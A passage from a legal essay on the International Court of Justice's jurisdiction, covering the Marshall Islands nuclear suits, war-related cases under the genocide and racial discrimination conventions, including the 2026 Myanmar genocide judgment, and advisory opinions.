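Some American critics objected to compulsory jurisdiction regardless of how the judges ruled. *The Case for Ignoring the World Court*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, described binding rulings as a fundamental transfer of sovereignty and noted that even the NATO treaty does not automatically commit the United States to war. The United States gave up less than this suggests in its 1946 declaration, which it could withdraw on six months' notice. But it gave up control over any case that another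 state filed within those six months, and the Nicaragua case showed how damaging a single case could be.

### Proposals for a narrower declaration

D'Amato wanted the United States to accept the optional clause again on better terms. He would have dropped the Connally and Vandenberg reservations, adopted the British twelve-month rule, and kept the six months' notice but allowed a shorter period against any state that had reserved one for itself. Under his proposal, the Court could declare what the law required in cases about ongoing hostilities but could not issue orders, so the Security Council would never have to choose between enforcing a judgment and keeping the peace.

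Sofaer told D'Amato in a letter that "clever drafting" could not guarantee that the Court would respect a reservation. D'Amato replied that he saw no evidence that the judges had ignored the clear meaning of words. His reply is accurate about their treatment of the Vandenberg reservation but too favorable to their reading of "still in force". A weakness of his own proposal is that it would have left the Court free to find publicly that the United States had broken the law. That finding did the United States more harm than the Court's orders, because it ignored the orders.

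In 1988, after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that all permanent members of the Security Council accept compulsory jurisdiction, the Reagan administration offered to let the Court decide specific kinds of dispute with the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Support for World Court*, the administration still opposed giving the Court any authority over national security or the use of force. It would therefore have been very unlikely to accept D'Amato's compromise.

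The American Bar Association, the main professional body for American lawyers, went further than D'Amato. Its draft declaration, which its members approved in August 1994 and which appears in *Reports to the House of Delegates* (1995), had no general exclusion for force, self-defence or national security. It excluded only action under decisions of the Security Council or regional bodies. The drafters argued that an exclusion for self-defence would defeat its own purpose, because to apply it the judges would have to decide whether the United States had really acted in self-defence, the very question the government would want to keep from them. A self-judging exclusion would avoid this, but any state that the United States sued could use it too. An exclusion for "hostilities" would be easier for judges to apply, but the drafters doubted that anyone could write one clear enough to settle at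 the start of a case. No American government has adopted either proposal, and the United States has made no new declaration since 1986.

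## The Marshall Islands suits against nuclear-armed states

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, Pacific atolls it governed on behalf of the United Nations. People on the affected atolls had to leave their ancestral lands, and thousands were exposed to radioactive material, according to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017). The Marshall Islands joined the UN as an independent state in 1991 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

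On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications at the ICJ against all nine states it believed had nuclear weapons: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. It asked the Court to declare that these states were breaching a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, and to order them to comply within a year, by starting negotiations if necessary. It did not seek compensation for the nuclear tests carried out on its islands.

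Of the nine states the Marshall Islands sued, only Britain, India and Pakistan had declarations under the optional clause. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to accept the Court's jurisdiction for this case, but none did, so the Court never entered those applications on its list. One of the six was the United States, which had carried out the nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands and had ended its declaration after Nicaragua sued it. Britain had to answer the suit, although it had tested its first bomb off Australia.

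The Marshall Islands had deposited its own declaration on 24 April 2013, exactly a year before it filed. That satisfied Britain's twelve-month rule for new declarations, so the filing date was probably deliberate.

### The duty to negotiate

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits each party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The Marshall Islands said that Britain had broken this commitment by not pursuing such negotiations, by improving its weapons and planning to keep them indefinitely, and by opposing other states' efforts to start talks.

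The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no disputes clause, but the Marshall Islands could still sue Britain over it because Britain had accepted the Court's jurisdiction by a declaration under the optional clause. A government that leaves a disputes clause out of an arms treaty can still be sued over the treaty if its declaration is broad enough.

India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Marshall Islands relied on customary law in its suits against them. It could point to the Court's 1996 opinion that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. India denied that it had any such duty. It initially told the Court that there was no jurisdiction and did not attend a procedural meeting, but later participated fully. One of its lawyers was Alain Pellet, who later advised governments to keep such cases away from the Court.

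### The awareness test

Britain raised five preliminary objections and India four. In each case, the Court ruled only on the first, that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. Its jurisdiction under the optional clause extends only to "legal disputes", and it has long defined a dispute as a disagreement on a point of law or fact, in which one side positively opposes the other's claim.

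In the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the majority of the International Court of Justice said that a dispute exists when the evidence shows that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant positively opposed its views. The applicant must normally show that the dispute existed on the day it filed. The application itself cannot create the dispute, because the respondent would then have no chance to react to the claim before being sued.

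The Marshall Islands had never raised the matter directly with Britain, although senior British personnel had visited the islands before the case began. It therefore had to rely on what it had said and done in public.

| Evidence of a dispute with Britain | Why the Court found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| Speech at a UN meeting in September 2013 urging nuclear-armed states to "intensify efforts" on disarmament | It asked for more effort and did not allege a breach |
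| Statement at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014 that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations | It did not specify any British conduct, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and Britain was absent |
| Opposite votes on a General Assembly resolution of December 2013 | The resolution made many points, and a vote does not show a state's view on each |
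| Britain's renewal of its weapons and its statements that this was lawful | The Marshall Islands had not complained about this conduct specifically enough for Britain to know of the accusation |
| The application and the arguments in court | They came too late |

The Nayarit statement was the strongest evidence of a dispute because it accused every nuclear-armed state of breaking the law. Britain's absence from the conference made little difference. India had attended, but the majority in the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) on the Indian case still found the statement too general to call for a reply. By that standard, the Marshall Islands would have had to tell each of the nine states it sued what that state had done wrong.

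India also argued that it had consistently voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution calling for disarmament negotiations. The Marshall Islands had voted for it only once in the ten years to 2012, and had opposed it or abstained in the other nine. The Court did not need this argument to decide the case.

### How the judges divided

In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the President, Ronny Abraham of France, used his casting vote to uphold the objection. The judges upheld India's objection by nine votes to seven. Pakistan also won by a majority on the same ground, according to McNair Chambers' *ICJ Holds No Jurisdiction to Hear Marshall Islands Cases*.

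Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf accounts for the difference between the Court's votes in the British and Indian cases. *Nuclear Weapons and the Court* explains that he alone distinguished the British case from the other two. He found no dispute with India or Pakistan because both had consistently supported disarmament, whereas Britain had opposed the resolutions that the Marshall Islands relied on. His distinction fits the states' voting records, but a state can support disarmament talks and still deny that the law requires them, as India did.

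All six judges from nuclear-armed states (Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States) voted to dismiss the British case, as did the judges from Italy and Japan. The other eight judges voted against dismissal. Posner and de Figueiredo's test for favouritism towards military allies would not detect this pattern, because China and Russia are not Britain's allies, yet as nuclear powers they shared its interest in the outcome.

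One vote on a narrow point cannot prove bias, and the judges did not divide neatly by their governments' defence policies. Peter Tomka, from Slovakia, a NATO member, and James Crawford, from Australia, an American ally, both found that a dispute existed. Alvarez-Jimenez nevertheless wrote in *The International Law Gaze* that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States", and compared the judgment with the Court's 1974 decision to end New Zealand's case over French nuclear tests.

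### Whether the test was new

In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford* (2016), Crawford wrote that neither the Court nor its predecessor had before rejected a case outright because no dispute existed when the applicant filed. He denied that the law required the respondent to be aware that the applicant opposed its views, and thought the Court could consider evidence from after the filing. He also found that a dispute existed in the case against Pakistan.

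Several other judges also criticized the majority's awareness test. *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf* calls awareness a subjective criterion and an undesirable departure from the Court's consistent case law. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sebutinde* calls it a "new legal prerequisite." *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* accepts that awareness may help to confirm a dispute, but not that an applicant must prove it, and adds that the Marshall Islands had met the majority's test anyway. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* also favors less emphasis on awareness, although Bhandari voted with the majority.

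The majority said the test was already implicit in earlier decisions, citing judgments in Georgia's suit against Russia (2011) and Nicaragua's suit against Colombia (March 2016). It also pointed out that a state cannot explain itself, change its policy or offer to settle if it does not know it is being accused. The test is also easy to meet, since a single letter to the British government setting out the accusation would probably have been enough.

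The dissenters seem right that the majority created a new requirement when it held that the respondent must have known of the claim. Earlier judges had treated the respondent's knowledge as useful evidence of a disagreement, not as a requirement. The majority also repeated in the same judgment that an applicant need not negotiate, protest formally or give notice before suing under the optional clause, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing a case because the respondent did not know of the claim.

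The charge of formalism is also fair. British ministers had told Parliament in 2006 and 2010 that renewing the country's nuclear weapons was consistent with the treaty, and by the hearings in March 2016 the two governments clearly disagreed. The Marshall Islands could have fixed the defect by sending a letter and filing again. In 1984 the Court had spared Nicaragua a pointless second filing over the friendship treaty. Crawford invoked a similar principle, named after the Mavrommatis case of 1924, under which judges overlook a defect that the applicant could easily repair. The majority did not do the same for the Marshall Islands, whose chance to file again narrowed in 2017, when Britain and Pakistan tightened their declarations.

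These judgments are reassuring for governments that worry about the Court exceeding their consent to its jurisdiction. Although the three states had made general declarations accepting that jurisdiction, the Court dismissed the claims about nuclear weapons on the narrowest ground available. But together with the Nicaragua judgment, these judgments show that the Court's strictness about jurisdiction varies from case to case. A government deciding whether to accept the optional clause therefore cannot safely assume that the Court would dismiss a case against it as it did the case against Britain.

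### How applicants adapted

The awareness test has not kept later applicants out of court. Before The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya minority, it sent a diplomatic note accusing Myanmar of breaching the Genocide Convention. Myanmar did not reply, and later argued that there was no dispute because it had never rejected the accusation. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in its 2022 judgment. It said that a respondent could otherwise prevent a dispute by keeping silent, and that Myanmar could not have been unaware of The Gambia's position after UN investigators' reports and the note. South Africa likewise sent Israel a note on 21 December 2023, eight days before suing it over the war in Gaza.

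A warning can still hurt an applicant that relies on the optional clause. If the respondent's declaration lets it withdraw or add a reservation immediately, a letter setting out the claim gives it time to do so before the applicant files. The United States tried a similar move against Nicaragua in 1984 but failed because it had promised six months' notice. Some states have made no such promise. Applicants that sue under a treaty run less risk, because leaving a treaty usually takes months.

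### Objections the Court never reached

Britain and India both argued that the Court could not judge them without the other nuclear powers. Under the Monetary Gold principle, named after a 1954 case, the Court will not decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the rights or duties of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. Judge Tomka rejected the objection that there was no dispute, but he voted that the British case could not proceed because he thought the Court could not assess one nuclear power's conduct without the others. Judge Crawford would have left the question to the merits, and Judge Bhandari thought the Court should have dealt with it at once.

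No state can negotiate disarmament alone, so if Britain says that Russia would not have negotiated, the judges need to know whether that is true. But if Russia's absence bars the Court from ruling on Britain's conduct, states could hardly ever enforce a duty that several governments must perform together, because one government outside the Court's jurisdiction would prevent a ruling against the others. The Court decided the Nicaragua case without El Salvador, but in that case it could determine whether the United States had mined a harbour without ruling on El Salvador's conduct.

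Both respondents also relied on reservations. India's 1974 declaration excludes disputes connected with hostilities, armed conflict and self-defence. It is debatable whether this covers a nuclear arsenal kept for deterrence but never used. The Court did not decide the question, so governments still do not know how far such a reservation protects them in disputes about weapons.

Finally, both said a judgment would have no practical effect. The Marshall Islands wanted an order to begin negotiations, which a single state can obey, but it also wanted the Court to find that each state had failed to conclude them, which no state can do alone.

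### The suit in California

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands also sued the United States in a federal court in California, again over Article VI. A judge dismissed the suit on 3 February 2015. According to ASIL, he found that the Marshall Islands lacked standing, that the case raised a political question, and that an order to only one party to the treaty could not remedy the injury. The last reason resembled the objection about practical effect that Britain and India raised in The Hague.

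The appeals court agreed on 31 July 2017. Writing for the court, McKeown (2017), in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States of America*, held that Article VI is not self-executing, so American judges cannot enforce it directly. She found that phrases such as "effective measures" and "at an early date" contain no standard a judge could apply. She also held that the US Constitution lets the President decide when and how to negotiate, and that an order to negotiate would make the judiciary a "nanny to the executive".

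Her ruling partly supports Trudeau's worry about deciding vital issues on inadequate law, because Article VI barely specifies what a state must offer or accept. But much of the ruling concerns the division of power inside the American government, which would not prevent an international court from finding a breach. An arms treaty that set a number of warheads and a date would also give judges a much more specific obligation to apply.

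McKeown quoted a 1969 Senate debate in which J. William Fulbright, chairman of the foreign relations committee, assured a colleague that nobody could enforce the treaty against the United States. In the California case, however, the government accepted that the treaty is legally binding and that a breach "may give rise to international legal remedies". The Marshall Islands had already sought such a remedy at the ICJ, where the United States had declined to appear.

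## Wars brought to the Court under the genocide and racial discrimination treaties

The Marshall Islands could make only three nuclear powers answer its claims, because the other six had made no declaration. A state under attack often faces an opponent that has not made one either. The UN Charter forbids aggression, and the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners and civilians in wartime, but neither contains a compromissory clause. The Genocide Convention of 1948 and the racial discrimination convention of 1965 each have one, and most states belong to both. Applicants therefore sue over the part of a war that one of these treaties covers.

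Article IX of the Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty's "interpretation, application or fulfilment", including disputes about whether a state is responsible for genocide. Article 22 of the racial discrimination convention covers disputes that the states have not settled by negotiation or through the treaty's procedures.

### How much of a war the Court can judge

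Bosnia sued what is now Serbia under Article IX in March 1993, during the Bosnian war. In its 2007 judgment, the Court said that it had the power to rule only on genocide, not on other crimes. It found that mass killings had taken place in many parts of Bosnia, but it found the intent to destroy a group, which genocide requires, only at Srebrenica in July 1995. *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), by the law firm Akin, recounts that the judges could not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia. They held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent it and for failing to help punish it. In 2015 they dismissed Croatia's claim against Serbia, and Serbia's counter-claim, because neither side had proved intent.

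The narrow basis for jurisdiction distorts what applicants allege. An invaded state may have good evidence that the invader shelled a town unlawfully, but Article IX of the Genocide Convention doesn't let it sue over that. It has to allege a breach of the Convention, usually genocide itself, which is much harder to prove. If the claim fails, the respondent can present the judgment as an acquittal, even though the judges never considered whether it had committed war crimes.

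Fontanelli explains that states sue anyway because a ruling on part of a grievance is better than none. The applicant can also describe the whole conflict to the judges as background, and the respondent has to defend itself in public for years, so an applicant may gain even from a case it expects to lose.

Respondents have objected since at least 1980 that the case before the Court is part of a wider conflict. That year Iran told the Court that the seizure of American diplomats was only a "marginal and secondary aspect of an overall problem". The Court replied that it can hear a legal dispute even when that dispute is part of a wider political one. It has kept to that answer and does not ask what a conflict is mainly about, though arbitrators under the law of the sea convention sometimes do. In 2015 a tribunal hearing Mauritius's claims about the Chagos islands decided that the "relative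 weight" of the dispute lay in sovereignty over the islands, and dismissed the claims that depended on sovereignty.

Fontanelli attributes the difference between the two approaches partly to differences between the applicants. Mauritius needed the arbitrators to decide who owned the islands, a question outside the convention. States suing at the ICJ have usually been careful to leave out anything that would require a ruling on the wider conflict. This makes their claims hard to dismiss, but it also means winning will not settle the war.

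### Georgia, Ukraine and the duty to negotiate first

Georgia sued Russia on 12 August 2008, at the end of a five-day war over the breakaway region of South Ossetia. It alleged that Russia and its local allies were driving out ethnic Georgians, in breach of the racial discrimination convention. Russia answered that the real dispute was about the status of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region. "This is not a case about racial discrimination," its lawyers said. Georgia replied that ethnic cleansing is still discrimination when an army carries it out.

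On 1 April 2011 the Court held, by twelve votes to four, that Georgia and Russia had a dispute about racial discrimination, though only from 9 August 2008. It then held, by ten votes to six, that it had no jurisdiction. It read the words "not settled by negotiation" in Article 22 to mean that a state must make a genuine attempt to negotiate about the matters the treaty covers before suing. Georgia had talked to Russia for years about peacekeeping and refugees, but it had not tried to negotiate about discrimination in the three days between the start of the dispute and its application. Five of the dissenters wrote jointly that the dispute had begun earlier than the majority found, and that Georgia had already tried to negotiate.

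The condition gives a respondent some warning, much like the awareness test that the Marshall Islands failed, but a state with time to prepare can easily satisfy it. Ukraine exchanged notes with Russia and met its officials over more than two years before suing in January 2017 under the racial discrimination convention and the treaty against terrorist financing. In 2019 the Court found that this was enough. It also held that a state may either negotiate or use the racial discrimination convention's committee procedure, and need not do both.

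Ukraine then lost most of its case on the merits. On 31 January 2024 the Court found that Russia had breached the racial discrimination convention in one respect, by restricting schooling in Ukrainian in occupied Crimea, and had breached the financing treaty by failing to investigate suspects whom Ukraine had named. Both votes were thirteen to two. The judges held that "funds" in the financing treaty do not include weapons. Russia's supply of arms to separatists in eastern Ukraine, Ukraine's main complaint, therefore fell outside the treaty.

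The Court read the text of the racial discrimination convention just as closely in two other suits. In 2021 it voted eleven to six to dismiss Qatar's case against the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had expelled Qatari citizens. The convention forbids discrimination by "national origin", and the majority held that this does not mean a person's current nationality. In 2024 the Court refused to hear Azerbaijan's claim that environmental damage in territory Armenia had occupied amounted to racial discrimination. That claim was part of one of the suits the two countries had brought against each other after their 2020 war.

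### A false accusation of genocide

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin said that the purpose was to protect people in the Donbas region from genocide by the Ukrainian government. Two days later Ukraine used this accusation to sue Russia under Article IX. It did not accuse Russia of genocide. Its argument ran as follows:

1. Russia says that Ukraine is committing genocide, and Ukraine denies it, so the two states have a dispute about the Genocide Convention.
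2. The convention obliges its parties to prevent and punish genocide.
3. A state that invokes this duty in bad faith, to stop a genocide that does not exist, abuses the convention and so breaches it.
4. The invasion, and Russia's recognition of two separatist republics in the Donbas, are therefore breaches that the Court can judge.

This succeeded at first. On 16 March 2022, the Court ordered Russia by thirteen votes to two to suspend its military operations. The order was interim, so it required only apparent jurisdiction.

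On 2 February 2024, after 32 other states had intervened, the judges rejected the third and fourth steps by twelve votes to four. They reasoned that even if Russia had made the accusation in bad faith, that would not breach the duty to prevent and punish genocide. Whether one state may invade another, or recognise part of it as independent, depends on other rules of international law, over which Article IX gives the Court no power. The judges voted thirteen to three to keep only Ukraine's request for a declaration that there is no credible evidence that it committed genocide in the Donbas.

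If Ukraine wins, the Court will clear it of genocide without condemning the invasion. In December 2025 the judges also admitted Russia's counter-claims accusing Ukraine of genocide, so Ukraine now has to defend itself in the case it brought.

The 2024 judgment is reassuring for a government worried about the limits of its consent, because the Court refused to turn the Genocide Convention into a general ban on aggression. But the 2022 order had by then bound Russia to halt a war for almost two years, based on a claim that the Court later found it could not hear. Because Russia ignored the order, it suffered less harm than a government that usually obeys courts would have.

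### Reservations to Article IX

A state can avoid such cases by entering a reservation to Article IX when it joins the Genocide Convention. The United States, China and India are among those that have done so. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, Yugoslavia sued ten members of the alliance and accused them of genocide. Within five weeks the Court struck the cases against the United States and Spain off its list because both had reservations to Article IX. It did not dismiss the cases against the other eight states until 2004, ruling that Yugoslavia had not been entitled to use the Court in 1999.

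The Democratic Republic of the Congo tried to overcome such a reservation when it sued Rwanda for invading it. It argued that because the ban on genocide is a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may exempt itself, a state cannot exclude the Court's jurisdiction over it. The Court rejected this argument on 3 February 2006 by fifteen votes to two. The reservation kept the Court from judging whether Rwanda had committed genocide, but Rwanda still had a duty not to commit it. Even a peremptory norm does not give the Court jurisdiction over a state that has not consented to it.

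Five judges in the majority wrote in a joint opinion that it was not self-evident that a reservation to Article IX is compatible with the purpose of the convention. Their doubt has some force, because a state that accepted no court's jurisdiction would be the only judge of its own conduct. But governments negotiated a convention that does not prohibit reservations, and if the Court invalidated one, it would be exercising jurisdiction over a state that had expressly refused it.

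Sudan raised the point again on 5 March 2025, when it sued the UAE, accusing it of arming a militia that was committing genocide against the Masalit people of Darfur. The UAE had a reservation, and on 5 May the Court refused interim measures by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from its list by nine to seven. The second vote was close because the judges disagreed about whether to end the case so early. With a reservation, a state can thus end in two months a suit it might otherwise have to defend for a decade.

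A reservation to Article IX, the Genocide Convention's clause on the Court's jurisdiction, protects a state only as long as its government keeps it. Rwanda withdrew its reservation in 2008, which is why the Congo could invoke the Convention against it again in 2026. Myanmar had a reservation to Article VIII, which deals with appeals to other UN bodies, but none to Article IX.

### Suing without being injured

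Bangladesh had an obvious reason to sue Myanmar, because more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape a campaign by Myanmar's army. But Bangladesh has a reservation to Article IX, which by reciprocity would have let Myanmar block the suit. The Gambia, in West Africa, has no such reservation. It sued Myanmar on 11 November 2019 with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of 57 mainly Muslim countries.

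Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury and was acting for the Organisation, which could not sue because it is not a state. In July 2022, the International Court of Justice unanimously rejected the argument that the Organisation was the real applicant (*The Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2022). It upheld The Gambia's right to bring the claim by fifteen votes to one, with the Chinese judge Xue Hanqin dissenting.

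Their reasoning starts from the purpose of the treaty. Unlike a party to a trade agreement, a state that promises not to commit genocide gains nothing for itself from the other parties' promises. All the parties share an interest in preventing genocide, so each owes the duty to every other party, which lawyers call a duty *erga omnes partes*. If only an injured state could enforce such duties, no state could sue when a government attacked its own people, as governments that commit genocide often do. The Court had already applied this reasoning to the torture convention in its 2012 judgment in Belgium's case against Senegal.

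In 1966, Ethiopia and Liberia lost their case over South West Africa because the Court held that they had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the people there. Many of the new states that then distrusted the Court for protecting the powerful can now sue without showing such an interest.

The ruling makes the risk of a compromissory clause harder to predict. A government could once list the neighbours and rivals that might have a claim. Under the Genocide Convention, it must now count every party without a reservation to Article IX, more than a hundred states, including many it could never have harmed. The same reasoning might apply to treaties banning nuclear or biological weapons, since these also protect an interest that all their members share. If one of these treaties had a clause like Article IX, any member could probably sue over a breach.

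### The judgment against Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the International Court of Justice held Myanmar responsible for genocide, the first time it had held any state responsible for committing that crime. The Court examined the attacks on Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu in detail, then reviewed other attacks and looked for common features. It accepted an estimate that the army had killed at least 10,000 people, and found that about 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed. The guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* lists the votes.

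| Question | Court's answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it fail to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it fail to punish those responsible? | Yes | 11–4 |
| Did it fail to pass the laws the convention requires? | Yes | 14–1 |
| Did it directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide? | No | 14–1 |

Genocide is any of five acts listed in the convention, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The Gambia alleged four of these acts. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court found that The Gambia had proved three: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births. It had not proved the fourth, that Myanmar deliberately imposed conditions of life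 meant to destroy the group physically. About 815,000 Rohingya had lived in northern Rakhine, where the attacks took place, and the Court considered this number alone enough to make them a substantial part of the group.

There was no written order for the army to destroy the Rohingya, so the result depended on whether the judges could infer intent from other evidence. They kept the strict test from the Bosnian and Croatian cases, under which intent to destroy must be the "only reasonable inference" from the evidence, but applied it to all the evidence together. The factors Akin lists include years of discrimination, a hate campaign run by the military, the choice of Rohingya villages as targets, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the resettlement of other people on the cleared land. Some of these are not among the five genocidal acts, but the majority used them as evidence of why the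 army had committed those that are. The majority also drew inferences from Myanmar's refusal to cooperate with investigators.

Myanmar said it was fighting insurgents who had attacked its security posts, and the Court accepted that the attacks took place. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court rejected both counterinsurgency and forced displacement as reasonable alternative explanations. The Court also held that an army can pursue a military aim and intend to destroy a group at the same time, so proof of a military aim does not disprove intent to destroy the group.

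In a joint opinion, the six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations of human rights. But they thought that either an intention to drive the Rohingya out or an intention to punish them collectively could reasonably explain what the army did, so intent to destroy was not the only reasonable inference. In their view, the majority had weakened the test by relying on many background facts, none of which excluded the alternatives.

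The majority is right that one motive does not exclude another. An army that only wanted people to leave would also seem to have little reason to attack them on the road to the border. But most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine reached Bangladesh alive, which fits expulsion better than a plan to kill as many as possible. The Court avoided this difficulty partly by holding that a group can be destroyed without the death or physical injury of its members. Among other things, it counted the lasting mental harm caused by separating families, burning homes and making return impossible.

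Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, criticise this approach for making genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. This matters for consent because Article IX gives the Court jurisdiction over genocide but not over those other wrongs, so the Court can judge more of a war if more of them count towards genocide. By joining the treaty, Myanmar accepted the risk that judges would define genocide more broadly than it expected. However, the judges still required intent, and they rejected two of The Gambia's claims.

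The Court ordered Myanmar to pass the missing laws, investigate suspects and punish them where warranted, and guarantee that it would not repeat the violations. Myanmar must allow the Rohingya to return safely, restore or replace their property, and pay compensation where that does not repair the damage. It has two years to report on what it has restored and what compensation it proposes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026), Myanmar's spokeswoman called the judgment "unfair" and pointed out that the judges had not been unanimous.

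These orders extend the idea of a shared interest beyond the 2022 ruling on standing. The Gambia obtained reparation for people who are not its citizens and whom it does not represent. A government sued by a state that was not itself injured may therefore have to pay and to change what it does on its own territory, as well as being declared in breach of the law.

### The cases over Gaza

South Africa sued Israel on 29 December 2023 over the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October. South Africa also relies on Article IX and a shared interest. In May 2024 the Court ordered Israel, by thirteen votes to two, to halt its offensive in Rafah insofar as it might create conditions that could destroy the Palestinians in Gaza as a group. Israel denies genocide. JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya* reports that Israel said in its March 2026 filing that its campaign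 was aimed at Hamas and other armed groups.

The Myanmar judgment does not bind the judges in this case because, as Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* notes, a judgment binds only the parties to it under the Court's Statute. But the Court ruled that a military aim can exist alongside genocidal intent, so Israel cannot win merely by showing that it was fighting Hamas. South Africa still has to show that genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference from the evidence. Human Rights Watch says that before the Myanmar judgment, American officials tried to pressure the Court and its judges over the legal threshold for genocide.

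South Africa's reply is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's next pleading on 22 May 2029, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). A final judgment is therefore unlikely before 2030. Until then, the interim orders are the only rulings in the case, and the Court issued them without deciding whether Israel had broken the convention.

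Nicaragua has sued Germany, which is not itself fighting. Nicaragua says that by supplying arms to Israel, Germany failed to prevent genocide and helped Israel violate the laws of war. On 30 April 2024 the Court refused interim measures by fifteen votes to one, after noting that the value of Germany's new export licences had fallen sharply since late 2023. It also refused Germany's request to drop the case, and it held hearings in September 2026. Germany has invoked the Monetary Gold principle, which Britain and India raised against the Marshall Islands. The Court would find it hard to rule that Germany helped Israel break the law without first ruling that Israel broke it, and Israel is not a party to the case. If Germany's objection fails, any government that arms an ally will have to consider whether a third state might sue it over the ally's conduct.

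### Whether these suits deter new consent

Tomuschat thought it self-evident that the risk of such suits leads governments to leave clauses giving the Court jurisdiction out of new treaties. His examples of suits that surprise the respondent were Georgia's case against Russia and the cases against NATO members. Fontanelli is more tentative about linking such suits to the missing clauses. The suits could have this effect even if the Court stays within its jurisdiction, because a government that wins, as Russia did in 2011, may conclude that even a harmless-looking clause can bring a war before judges.

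New clauses had already become rare by the 1980s, before Bosnia, Yugoslavia and Georgia brought their suits, so the suits probably do not fully explain the decline. The British lawyer Rosalyn Higgins, later President of the Court, suggested another cause in 1991 lectures that Fontanelli quotes. She said governments had a growing choice of other ways to settle disputes.

The suits may still have made a recovery less likely. Fontanelli finds that since 1994 virtually all new clauses have let a state opt out or apply only if it opts in, which would protect governments from surprises. But negotiators adopted that form before most of the surprising cases. Not many governments have tried to escape the clauses that already bind them, although a few have left treaties after being sued and others have considered leaving the genocide and racial discrimination treaties. At most, this evidence suggests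 that creative suits have reinforced governments' existing caution.

Defenders of the applicants reply that states chose these words. In 1948 Britain and Belgium proposed the phrase in Article IX about a state's responsibility for genocide, and other governments accepted it. A state that signed without a reservation to that article, as Myanmar and Israel did, can't fairly complain when another party accuses it of genocide, whether or not the killing took place in a war. The reply is weaker for Ukraine's claim that a false accusation of genocide breaches the convention, since nothing in the text suggests this rule. However, the Court dismissed the part of that claim that concerned the invasion.

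Governments are due to meet in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate a convention on crimes against humanity, such as widespread murder, torture or deportation of civilians, and will again have to decide whether to accept the Court's jurisdiction. The draft lets one state take another to the Court unless either has opted out. Under that clause, a state could sue over many wartime atrocities without having to prove genocide. If governments remove the clause, the record of their negotiations should give better evidence of what they fear than the number of old treaties can.

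## Advisory opinions on weapons and security

Israel withdrew its acceptance of the optional clause in 1985, and no treaty gives the Court jurisdiction over its occupation of Palestinian territory as a whole. The Court has nevertheless given three advisory opinions on that occupation, because the UN General Assembly asked for them.

### Who may ask, and when the Court may refuse

The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the Court about any legal question. Other UN organs and the specialized agencies may ask only about matters within their own activities, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The Assembly matters most in practice. The Council has made only one request, in 1970, about South Africa's presence in Namibia, and a permanent member can veto any further request. No state has a veto in the Assembly, where a request passes if more states vote for it than against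 it.

Suppose Bremia occupies a border province that Arland claims, and Bremia has never accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Arland cannot sue, but it can draft a question about the legal consequences of the occupation and persuade the General Assembly to send it to the Court. Bremia may submit arguments, as other states may, but it cannot stop the proceedings, because they depend on the votes of other governments and not on its consent.

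The Court first checks whether an authorized body has asked a legal question. Political motives do not disqualify the question. Under its Statute, the Court "may" give an opinion, so it can still decline to answer. It has held that it needs "compelling reasons" to decline, and it has never found any.

### How Eastern Carelia lost its force

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, once refused to give an advisory opinion. In April 1923 the Council of the League of Nations asked it about Eastern Carelia, a Russian province bordering Finland. According to the Court, the question was whether a 1920 peace treaty and an attached Russian declaration on the province's autonomy placed Russia under an obligation to Finland. Russia did not belong to the League and rejected any outside involvement.

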